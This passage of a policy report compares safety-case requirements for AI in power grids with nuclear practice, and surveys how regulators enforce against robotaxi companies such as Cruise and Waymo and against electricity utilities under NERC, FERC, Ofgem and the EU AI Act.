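If the standards are not published, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. If neither is available, a provider must work out for itself how to meet the requirements and record its method.

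### How the file compares with a safety case

Much of the file would be useful in a safety case.

| Part of a safety case | Closest match in the AI Act | What the Act does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool's stated purpose and accuracy | A claim that the grid stays stable with the tool in use |
| Evidence | Test results and records of the data | Tests alongside the other automation on the buyer's grid |
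| Argument | Reasons for each risk measure | Reasoning that connects all the evidence to the safety of the grid |
| Remaining doubts | Known limitations and remaining risks | An account of risks that neither design nor information could reasonably reduce |
| Independent review | None before the sale | Any outside reviewer |

The fourth row comes from Article 9(3), which limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This limit is fair to providers, who cannot rebuild a customer's network, but it could allow a grid provider to leave the risks it cannot reasonably reduce out of its safety case. In the example of the child behind the parked car, the most important part of the safety case was the admission of such a risk, that the car could not stop within 6 metres.

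The lack of a claim about the whole grid is a bigger gap. Suppose two neighbouring network companies buy load-shedding tools from different suppliers. A line between their networks becomes overloaded, and cutting 150 MW on either side would relieve it. Both tools detect the overload and both companies cut 150 MW, so customers lose 300 MW and the sudden drop in demand makes the local voltage rise sharply. Each tool worked as documented. The Act requires providers to make their systems resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, which might cover this. But neither supplier knows what the other has sold, and the Act does not require anyone who knows both networks to check how the tools interact.

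### Nuclear safety cases

Nuclear operators already have to make safety cases for their plants. In Great Britain, the licence for a nuclear site has 36 standard conditions. Condition 23 requires the operator to produce "an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits within which the plant must stay. Condition 14 requires arrangements for preparing and assessing safety cases from design to decommissioning. Condition 22 requires the operator to control modifications and classify them by their importance to safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require the operator to get its agreement before making the most important ones.

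These conditions are not specific to AI, but they still apply to it. Suppose a nuclear plant installs AI that predicts which cooling pumps are wearing out. If engineers still inspect every pump on the old schedule, the safety case hardly relies on the AI, and a short justification will probably do. If the operator wants to use the predictions to justify inspecting half as often, plant safety depends on them, and the operator must show that they are good enough, even though the software is the same. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a grid tool mainly by its function, but the evidence it needs depends more on how much safety relies on it.

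Nuclear engineers have also had to use software that they could not prove free of faults. The Sizewell B power station, which opened in 1995, has a computer-based system to shut down the reactor. It also has a second, simpler protection system that does not use software, so the safety case does not depend on the software being faultless. For important software, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looks for evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and for independent checks of the finished product. Both kinds of evidence are harder to produce for a neural network, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

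The United States has a similar rule. A nuclear plant's owner can make many changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but needs approval if, for example, a change could cause important equipment to malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis has not covered. An AI controller would probably have trouble passing that test.

In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI. The regulators advise matching the level of scrutiny to the consequences of a failure and to how much the AI does without a person. They also recognise that no settled way exists to calculate how often an AI component will fail. Designers should therefore design the rest of the plant to stay safe when the AI is wrong, much as Sizewell B does with its second shutdown system. The principles are not binding, but a British operator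 that ignores them still needs a safety case that ONR finds adequate.

Early uses have been modest. The owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California announced a generative AI tool in late 2024 and planned to extend it across the site during 2025. The tool searches the plant's documents and does not control the reactors, so its use provides little evidence of how a regulator would treat AI that controlled them.

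### Should grids adopt the nuclear model?

NERC's standards, the EU's System Operation Guideline and Ofgem's 2025 guidance do not require a safety case for an AI tool. The closest requirement is in NERC's standard on Remedial Action Schemes, PRC-012-2. At least every five years, planners must check whether each scheme interacts badly with other protection and control systems. Except for limited-impact schemes, they must also check that the grid would remain stable if a faulty component triggered the scheme by mistake. These checks would do much to catch problems in the two load-shedding tools, but only if an AI tool counts as a Remedial Action Scheme, which is uncertain.

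Requiring the full safety documentation of a nuclear plant for every alarm-ranking tool would be absurd, because most power cuts end within hours, while a reactor accident can contaminate land for decades. The difference in potential harm is smaller for AI that can switch equipment across a region, since a long winter blackout can kill people.

A safety case is harder to write for a grid than for a nuclear plant, which has one operator and a fairly fixed design. A grid has many owners and changes daily as lines go out for maintenance and the wind drops, so a safety case written in April might not describe it in October. This is a serious problem, but British gas networks show that shared ownership does not rule out safety cases. Since 1996, a company has needed a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive before it can convey gas through a network. Where several companies share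 a network, a single emergency coordinator needs one too. Electricity moves faster than gas, so a safety case for AI on the grid would have to cover a range of grid conditions and state when the company must switch the AI off.

The 2006 Nimrod disaster is a reason for caution, because the aircraft's safety case was prepared on the assumption that the aircraft was already safe. A grid regulator with no machine learning specialists would be badly placed to notice if a company had made the same assumption about its AI system.

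A narrow safety-case rule seems worthwhile. It would apply to AI that operates equipment by itself and to AI that a company uses to justify removing another safeguard, such as a second operator. It would not cover forecasts or meter checks. The network company would write the case, since only it knows what else is running on its grid, and the supplier would have to provide the test data. The organisation that oversees the wider region could review the case. The central claim could simply be that the rest of the grid stays stable if the AI fails or disconnects the wrong district. Grid planners already run simulations of this kind for the loss of a line or a power station.

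## Enforcement against vehicle companies

A regulator that finds a fault in an automated vehicle might send the company a letter, order a recall, revoke a permit or refer the case to prosecutors, but few regulators can do all of these. NHTSA can order a recall across the United States, but it has no operating permit to suspend because it doesn't issue them. The California DMV, which leaves recalls to NHTSA, can bar a robotaxi company from the state's roads.

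### The tools, from mildest to most severe

Most cases begin with questions from a regulator, and NHTSA can compel a company to answer them. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can send what Covington calls "Preliminary Information Notices" about matters such as traffic violations or risky driving, and it can act against a company that does not reply. Regulators also send warnings, which carry no penalty by themselves. In July 2026, NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

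An operating limit lets a company continue under tighter conditions. The California DMV can cut the number of cars, shorten their hours, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a person in the vehicle. A recall requires the manufacturer to fix a safety defect, which for software usually means sending the cars an update over the mobile network.

Maximum fines vary widely. NHTSA can seek about $27,900 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The European Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. China's market regulator can fine a manufacturer 1% to 10% of the value of the affected cars for hiding a defect.

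Suspending a permit stops a service at once. Withdrawing a type approval stops the manufacturer from selling new vehicles of that design, but cars already sold stay on the road unless an authority also acts against them. Criminal prosecution of a company is the most severe and rarest tool.

| | Restrict or suspend | Order a recall | Fine | Prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Nobody, unless the vehicle runs under a federal exemption | NHTSA | NHTSA, by agreement or through the courts | Justice Department |
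| California | DMV, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Left to NHTSA | Public Utilities Commission | District attorneys |
| EU | National authorities | National authorities or the Commission | National authorities or the Commission | National prosecutors |
| Great Britain | Transport Secretary, once the new scheme starts | Vehicle standards agency | Transport Secretary, once the new scheme starts | Public prosecutors |
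| China | Industry ministry for vehicle approvals, local governments for road permits | Market regulator | Market regulator | State prosecutors |

Countries recognize each other's approvals under the UN's 1958 agreement, but only the authority that granted an approval can withdraw it. Another country that finds a fault can stop sales on its own territory and ask that authority to act. Authorities are also reluctant to withdraw approvals. After Volkswagen was caught using software to cheat emissions tests, Germany's KBA ordered a recall of about 2.4 million cars in 2015 but left their approvals in place.

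### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its automated driving system (ADS) then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

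More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to review its conduct. The firm found that staff had meant to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV maintained that it had seen only the footage up to the first stop.

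Cruise's omissions in its written reports are harder to excuse. Federal rules then required one report within a day and another within ten days, and Cruise left the dragging out of both, as Products Liability Law Reporter recounts. Cruise corrected the record the following month. It also reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to add details about what the ADS had done, according to its consent order with NHTSA.

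| When | Who acted | Sanction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise, under federal recall law | Recalled 950 cars to update their software | The car's response after a collision |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine | Withheld information |
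| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and a corrective action plan | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false record given to NHTSA |

Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide soon after losing its permits (Fortune, 2024). Prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (Justice Department, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted the offence, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if it met their conditions.

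The three fines came to $2,112,500. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the money can hardly have mattered. Losing the permits did matter, because Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Each fine was for what Cruise had told an agency or failed to tell it, not for hitting or dragging the woman. E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* points out that the robotaxi did not cause the original accident. Prosecutors charged Cruise over a crash that another driver began and the victim survived, although they brought no charge against Uber over the death in Tempe.

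Part of the reason is that false reports are easier to prove. A prosecutor mainly needs the report, the video and evidence of who had watched it, whereas proving that an ADS was criminally dangerous would mean arguing about what its designers should have foreseen. Regulators also have good reason to punish concealment harshly, because they depend on companies for nearly all their information. The drawback is that a company that reports honestly may not be fined for a dangerous car.

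A company can lose its permit even when there is no suggestion that it hid anything, as Pony.ai did in California after its 2021 crash. NHTSA handled the same crash with a recall of three cars and accepted the company's software fix.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the kind of conduct seen in the Cruise case a crime. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. The maximum prison sentence is much longer if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also lets the government issue compliance notices, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. These provisions have not been tested in practice because the authorisation scheme does not start until 2027.

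### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. An officer who did not stop the car can send the notice to the company's address, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). A company that does not forward a notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a priority case, risks having its permit restricted or losing it.

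The DMV reviews the incident behind a notice, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must correct, its spokesman Jonathan Groveman told the Miami Herald. Unlike a traffic ticket, the notice carries no set fine and adds no points to a licence. The California Assembly Transportation Committee thought it unclear what action, if any, would follow a notice.

The Teamsters union objects that robotaxi companies receive only a notice for offences that police can fine human drivers for. Arizona and Texas have changed their laws so that officers can cite robotaxis, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*.

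The unequal treatment is real, but fines might not achieve much. San Francisco already fines Waymo for parking offences. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026. The tickets from 2025 and 2026 total nearly $1 million, or less than about $120 each. The rise suggests that a company can treat small fines as a running cost, though it doesn't show that Waymo's cars park worse than before, because the fleet was growing quickly. A notice that leads the DMV to restrict a permit would hurt a company far more.

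Enforcement by notice depends on police issuing the notices and the DMV acting on them. During the rulemaking, San Francisco's transport agency warned that the draft form raised many questions for officers, and argued that issuing a notice should be no harder than citing a human driver. It also wanted the DMV to receive citations from automated enforcement, such as cameras. The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued or their outcomes. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether a lack of reported violations reflects good driving or officers giving up on the form.

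### Waymo on the freeway

Before April 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, when Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, the DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Waymo's case has since illustrated how the DMV's newer, narrower powers work.

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). In some cases they had driven past closed ramps, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Waymo took its cars off freeways in four regions in May, filed a recall in June and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

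In early November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Groveman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents on 18 May. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

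The DMV's restriction on Waymo took effect on 11 November, within a week of the Interstate 280 incident. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to 6 November, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to 10 November. The public learned of the restriction only on 17 November.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported. It still tests on freeways with a specialist in the car. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The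 DMV has given no timetable.

Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt on Highway 101, and it claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the ban could cause some harm, since passengers who want a quick trip to the airport may go with a human driver instead. But an average over millions of miles is weak evidence about a rare situation, and road workers behind the cones never chose to take that risk. A limit on one type of road seems proportionate, because Waymo keeps its city service, where most of its evidence comes from, and has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem.

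### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one. By early December, Austin's school district had issued Waymo 20 citations that school year, Quartz reported.

Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. The district recorded further violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day, and the company declined. In January 2026 the NTSB, which cannot penalise anyone, opened its own inquiry.

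In this case nobody had quite the right power. The school district could send citations but could not restrict the cars. NHTSA could pursue a recall but had no permit it could use to ban driving near schools at certain hours. California's DMV could have imposed such a limit, but the buses were in Texas and Georgia.

### Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes in glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars and is the last stage before it can seek a recall. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns reports that the system ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

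Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla for information after videos appeared to show its cars speeding and drifting into the wrong lane. In August the agency began to examine why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports have been riskier for companies since the Cruise case.

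The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers as well as automated vehicles, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing before the sales suspension would begin. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and neither suspension took effect.

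The case took more than three years, and Tesla kept selling the cars throughout. Once the threat of a month without sales in California became credible, Tesla complied within two months, probably because California is its largest American market and the lost sales would have cost it far more than any fine in the Cruise case.

### China

Chinese authorities can stop a local service quickly because cities issue the road permits. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by the company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, and its trial there stopped. On 31 March 2026 about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan after what police described as a system failure. Regulators then reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles across the country. If so, their response was much broader than California's after the San Francisco power cut, because it also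 blocked new permits for companies whose cars had not failed.

China relies on recalls for privately owned cars. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 saloons because their motorway assistance might not recognise or warn of a hazard in some extreme conditions. The recall followed a crash in March that killed three people shortly after the driver took over from the system. Xiaomi sent the fix as a software update.

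### Do software recalls change how cars behave?

Software recalls of robotaxis have a completion rate close to 100%, because the company owns its whole fleet and can update every car within days. Mechanical recalls, such as those for faulty airbags, leave more cars unrepaired because many owners never take them to a garage.

A completed recall may not have fixed the defect, because NHTSA does not normally test a remedy before the manufacturer installs it. The best-known failure is Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023. It followed an investigation of more than two years and was issued because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The update added warnings, but four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, having found 20 crashes in cars that already had it. The agency also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the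 remedy and could easily reverse it.

Waymo also had problems after recalls in 2026. In May, two weeks after a recall over flooded roads, the company suspended service in four southern cities, partly because its cars had driven into floodwater, according to SFist (2026). In November, after the construction-zone recall in June, three cars drove into a closure.

These cases probably make recalls look less effective than they are, because nobody reports on a car that correctly stops at a row of cones. Even the construction-zone fix may have helped. Waymo had 13 incidents in two months before the recall, and the DMV identified one closure that its cars entered in November. It is impossible to tell whether the cars' rate of mistakes fell without knowing how many closures they met in each period.

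Some apparent enforcement successes are weak evidence that the remedy worked. NHTSA closed an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars in August 2024 after a software recall, but by then Cruise had no driverless service that could show whether the fix worked.

The recalls that failed were each meant to correct a general weakness, such as inattentive drivers or poor recognition of temporary road layouts, which can appear in countless forms. Pony.ai's fault lay in one piece of code, and a regulator could reasonably accept the company's word that a recall had fixed a fault like that. For a general weakness, the regulator should ask for tests on situations the company did not use when it wrote the fix, and then for results from the road. The DMV's freeway restriction comes close to this, because it stays in place until Waymo produces the evidence. Under an ordinary recall, the cars keep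 driving, and NHTSA has to find new failures and open a new inquiry.

### Before approval or after harm

Under type approval, an authority can refuse a weak design before anyone is hurt, and the company bears the cost of delay. But the authority will also delay some good designs, and people may die in ordinary crashes that those designs would have prevented. Under American self-certification, the regulator waits for evidence of harm. Useful technology arrives sooner, but the first evidence may be an injured pedestrian, and proving a defect can take years, as in the Autopilot investigation, which lasted 28 months before the recall.

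California requires two approvals. The DMV must first approve a company's evidence before the company deploys its vehicles. Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", the test for a deployment permit, which gives the department wide discretion. The California Public Utilities Commission then approves the passenger service. In January 2026, Waymo asked the commission to authorise a new vehicle and an expansion to more of the state. The commission approved the request in August, over the protests of San Diego's transit agency (CPUC, 2026). This approval alone took more than six months, and companies understandably resent the wait.

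Approval did not prevent the freeway problem. Waymo had tested on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025, and the DMV had allowed the service. Construction closures change from night to night, so a test programme can miss layouts that cause problems. Regulators will approve some vehicles that later prove to have serious weaknesses, so their powers to act after approval matter as much as the care they take in the initial review.

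Regulators may not use a power that is too severe. The DMV hesitated to suspend Cruise in August 2023, and did so only after a woman had been dragged under a car. It restricted Waymo's freeway driving within a week, although nobody had been hurt. Approval authorities that apply the new UN rules should therefore work out, before their first serious case, how to bar a vehicle from one kind of road without withdrawing its approval.

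## Enforcement against electricity companies

California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways within a week, but no regulator can shut down a grid company while investigating it. Electricity regulators therefore rely mostly on fines, repair plans and orders to comply, which those in North America have used for almost two decades. The EU's powers over grid AI are newer, and some member states have not yet decided who will use them.

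### From audit to penalty

NERC leaves most enforcement to the six regional bodies listed in its *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Mid-Year Report* (2025). These bodies normally audit companies that run control rooms every three years and make other checks in between. They also expect companies to report their own violations, and early reporting usually lowers the penalty.

*Violation Trends and Compliance Enforcement Updates*, a set of slides from one regional body, outlines the next steps. Staff request information, assess the risk and review what the company has done or will do to fix the problem. In a control room, the fix might be retraining operators or replacing an alarm system. A violation that posed minimal risk can end as a "compliance exception", which does not count against the company when staff set a later penalty. Serious cases usually end in a settlement.

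If a company is fined, NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC. Under FERC's rules, the notice must identify the standard at issue and set out the facts, and the penalty takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing. FERC can review the penalty on its own initiative or at the company's request. FERC can also conduct its own investigation of a company.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A company that left a desk without a certified operator for ten days could in theory owe almost $16 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller.

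Few violations concern how operators respond to the information on their screens. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-reported operations and planning standard, which covers maintaining protection equipment, accounted for 89. A utility that buys an AI tool is probably more likely to be found in violation over how it controls software changes than over bad advice from the tool.

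### Alarms that nobody answered

In 2025 FERC approved a $1.25 million settlement between SERC, the regional body for the south-eastern United States, and the utility Entergy. SERC alleged that Entergy's staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves $1.25M SERC-Entergy Settlement* (2025). One was an alert at the Sabine substation, and the line outages that followed affected 26 industrial customers. The $1.25 million penalty was less than the maximum for one violation lasting one day.

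Entergy had already paid a $975,000 penalty in 2013, partly because it had no formal training for its system operators. National Law Review's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Imposes $975,000 Civil Penalty* compares this with $25 million for Florida Power and Light and $3.9 million for PacifiCorp. Those two investigations began after customers lost power, while Entergy's began with an audit. If that explains the difference, a utility with poorly trained operators pays much less when an auditor finds the problem before a blackout occurs.

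The Sabine case suggests how regulators might treat AI alarm tools. SERC called the alarms "exorbitant", presumably because there were so many, and suppliers design alarm-ranking software for this problem. But if such software had ranked the Sabine alert last, Entergy would still have been responsible for missing it.

Los Angeles's municipal utility agreed in October 2025 to pay $350,000 for giving false information during a reliability audit. According to Mondaq, its staff had left out relevant material that some senior people knew about, and the settlement stressed that a utility is responsible for its agents and consultants as well as its employees. A utility would probably also be responsible for answers about an AI tool that a software supplier drafted for it.

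Some penalties are small. Alberta MSA's *Notice of Specified Penalty* (2026) fined the province's grid operator $10,000 for breaking a rule on confirming emergency instructions. The rule covers spoken instructions from one person to another, so as worded it would not apply to electronic instructions from an AI system.

### Who will enforce the AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves enforcement of its rules on grid AI largely to national market surveillance authorities. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees outside assessors, by 17 June 2026. Another twelve had named one of the two, published a bill or announced a plan. The other six had named neither.

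This count slightly overstates the problem for electricity, where providers assess their own systems and the notifying authority hardly matters. Spain, for example, is in the middle group even though its AI agency is already a market surveillance authority. But states have been slow to name authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that names no authority, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*.

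A few energy regulators are involved in enforcement. Finland divided the work among several existing bodies, including its Energy Authority. Ireland divided it among 15 bodies, which appear to include its utilities regulator. Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity networks, but in June parliament had not yet passed the bill. Other countries chose different kinds of bodies, such as Italy's cybersecurity agency and Cyprus's communications commissioner.

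The choice of regulator will affect what an investigation finds. An energy regulator knows when disconnecting a district is reasonable but may never have examined a model's training data. A communications regulator may know how to examine the data but not how to judge the disconnection, and would need help from grid engineers who don't work for the company under investigation.

### Documents, orders and fines

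Once the high-risk duties apply, an authority will be able to obtain a grid tool's documentation, the data used to train and test it, and the logs that the provider controls. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

If a tool presents a risk and breaks the Act's requirements, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally in 15 working days or less. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines a withdrawal as stopping further supply, while a recall can mean disabling copies already in use. A recall could remove the same tool from several control rooms at once, so an authority would be wise to ask the grid companies first how they would manage without it.

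The maximum fine for breaking a provider's or deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

| Company | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Software start-up with a turnover of €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Larger supplier with a turnover of €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
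| Grid company with a turnover of €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |

A start-up that sold a bad tool would therefore face a far lower maximum fine than the grid company that bought it. Authorities must consider the seriousness of the violation and each company's responsibility, so they need not fine the buyer more, but they cannot fine the start-up more than €120,000, however bad the tool was. A company that gives an authority misleading information faces a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the lower of the two again applies.

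Each member state also decides to what extent authorities can fine public bodies. Sweden's national grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, is a state agency, so Swedish legislators could exempt it from fines.

Customers have a limited role in enforcement. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses high-risk AI to make certain decisions about them. This right does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because a company followed an AI system's advice cannot use the right to find out why.

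### Great Britain and South Korea

Ofgem's power comes from the licences that network companies, suppliers and large generators need in Great Britain. If a company breaks its licence conditions, Ofgem can order it to comply, fine it up to 10% of turnover or make it compensate customers. In the most serious cases it can revoke the licence.

Ofgem's response to the blackout of 9 August 2019 is a good indication of how it would treat a software fault. After lightning struck a transmission line, two large generators failed almost simultaneously, and more than a million customers lost power. One was the Hornsea One offshore wind farm, whose control system had reacted badly to a voltage disturbance. Ofgem pursued the licence holders rather than their software suppliers. Hornsea One's operating company and RWE, which owned the other generator, each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for energy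 consumers. The wind farm used conventional control software, but Ofgem is unlikely to be more lenient with a generator that uses a machine-learning controller.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is much milder, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company risks this fine if it fails to tell users about its use of AI, does not appoint a local representative when it needs one, or disobeys an order from the science ministry. The ministry could therefore fine a company for failing to provide human supervision only if the company had disobeyed an order to provide it.

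The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, so it should not impose fines before late January 2027. During that period, it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. Since the Act's supervision duty may apply only to the supplier, a power company that merely uses the tool might face no penalty under the Act.

### No known penalty over grid AI

No regulator appears to have fined a company or issued a formal order against one over its use of AI to operate a grid. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025*, which despite its title covers January to November 2026, lists eight cases, none of which concerns AI or a reliability standard.

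The closest case involves much older automation than AI, and it concerns the company's conduct rather than the automation's performance. Terra-Gen, a power producer, agreed in April to pay a $4.95 million penalty after FERC investigated whether it had disconnected two plants from automatic generation control to avoid instructions to reduce output. Terra-Gen admitted most of the violations but neither admitted nor denied market manipulation.

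The lack of AI cases has several likely explanations. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet and will cover few grid tools when they do. North America has no AI standard for companies to break. Outage forms include no question about AI, so an investigator may never learn that a tool influenced the operator.

Some cases could also be confidential. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept details of cybersecurity violations out of public notices to avoid helping attackers. If a supplier changed a model without the utility's approval and a regional body treated that as a cybersecurity violation, the public would probably never hear about it.

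There may also have been little to punish. Most of these tools only advise, and none has been publicly linked to a major blackout.

### A wrong recommendation, before and after December 2027

Suppose the load-shedding tool from the earlier example uses an outdated reading from a substation. It predicts that the overloaded line will fail in six minutes, so the operator disconnects 150 MW of customer load for two hours. One customer falls in the dark and breaks a hip. Engineers later find that the line would have held. The supplier knew that the tool performed badly when readings arrived late but left this out of the manual.

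| | EU, before 2 December 2027 | EU, from that date, if the high-risk duties apply | United States, at either date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Energy regulator, for a breach of electricity law | Energy regulator, and the market surveillance authority for a breach of deployer duties | Regional body, NERC and FERC, for a breach of a reliability standard |
| Software provider | No authority under the high-risk rules | Market surveillance authority | No authority under the reliability standards |
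| Operator | Normally only the employer | Normally only the employer | Employer, and NERC for gross or repeated violations |

In the United States, the utility may not have broken any reliability standard, because the standards do not clearly prohibit a company from disconnecting customers unnecessarily while trying to stay within its operating limits. A state regulator could still question the outage. If the prediction had been right and the operator had ignored it, the utility could have faced a case like Entergy's, so operators have a reason to follow a doubtful warning.

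FERC's authority over reliability covers users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, so it probably does not extend to a supplier that only sells software. The utility could sue the supplier for breach of contract, unless the contract excludes such claims.

From December 2027, an EU market surveillance authority would have a strong case against the supplier for not mentioning late readings, because the Act requires instructions to disclose such limitations. A supplier that had disclosed the problem and properly tested its tool might have a good defence, since one wrong recommendation does not prove that the tool's overall accuracy was inadequate.

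The injured customer may be able to act sooner. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for injuries caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The rules cover only products placed on the market after that date, and the customer would still have to show that the defect caused the fall.

The EU utility could face two investigations. Its energy regulator can already act if the utility broke electricity law, and EU law provides for fines of up to 10% of turnover for transmission companies. From December 2027, the market surveillance authority could also fine the utility if, for example, it had assigned the tool to someone without suitable training. When setting that fine, the authority must take into account any other fine for the same conduct.

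Control-room employees are unlikely to be fined in any of these situations. The AI Act uses "operator" to mean providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain. A control-room employee is normally none of these, because they use the tool under the utility's authority. In the United States, NERC can withdraw a control-room operator's certificate for gross or repeated violations, but following a plausible recommendation once should not be grounds for withdrawal.

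If the exemption for models already on the market covered the tool, the authority could not fine the supplier for breaching the high-risk duties, even though the customer was injured after those duties took effect.
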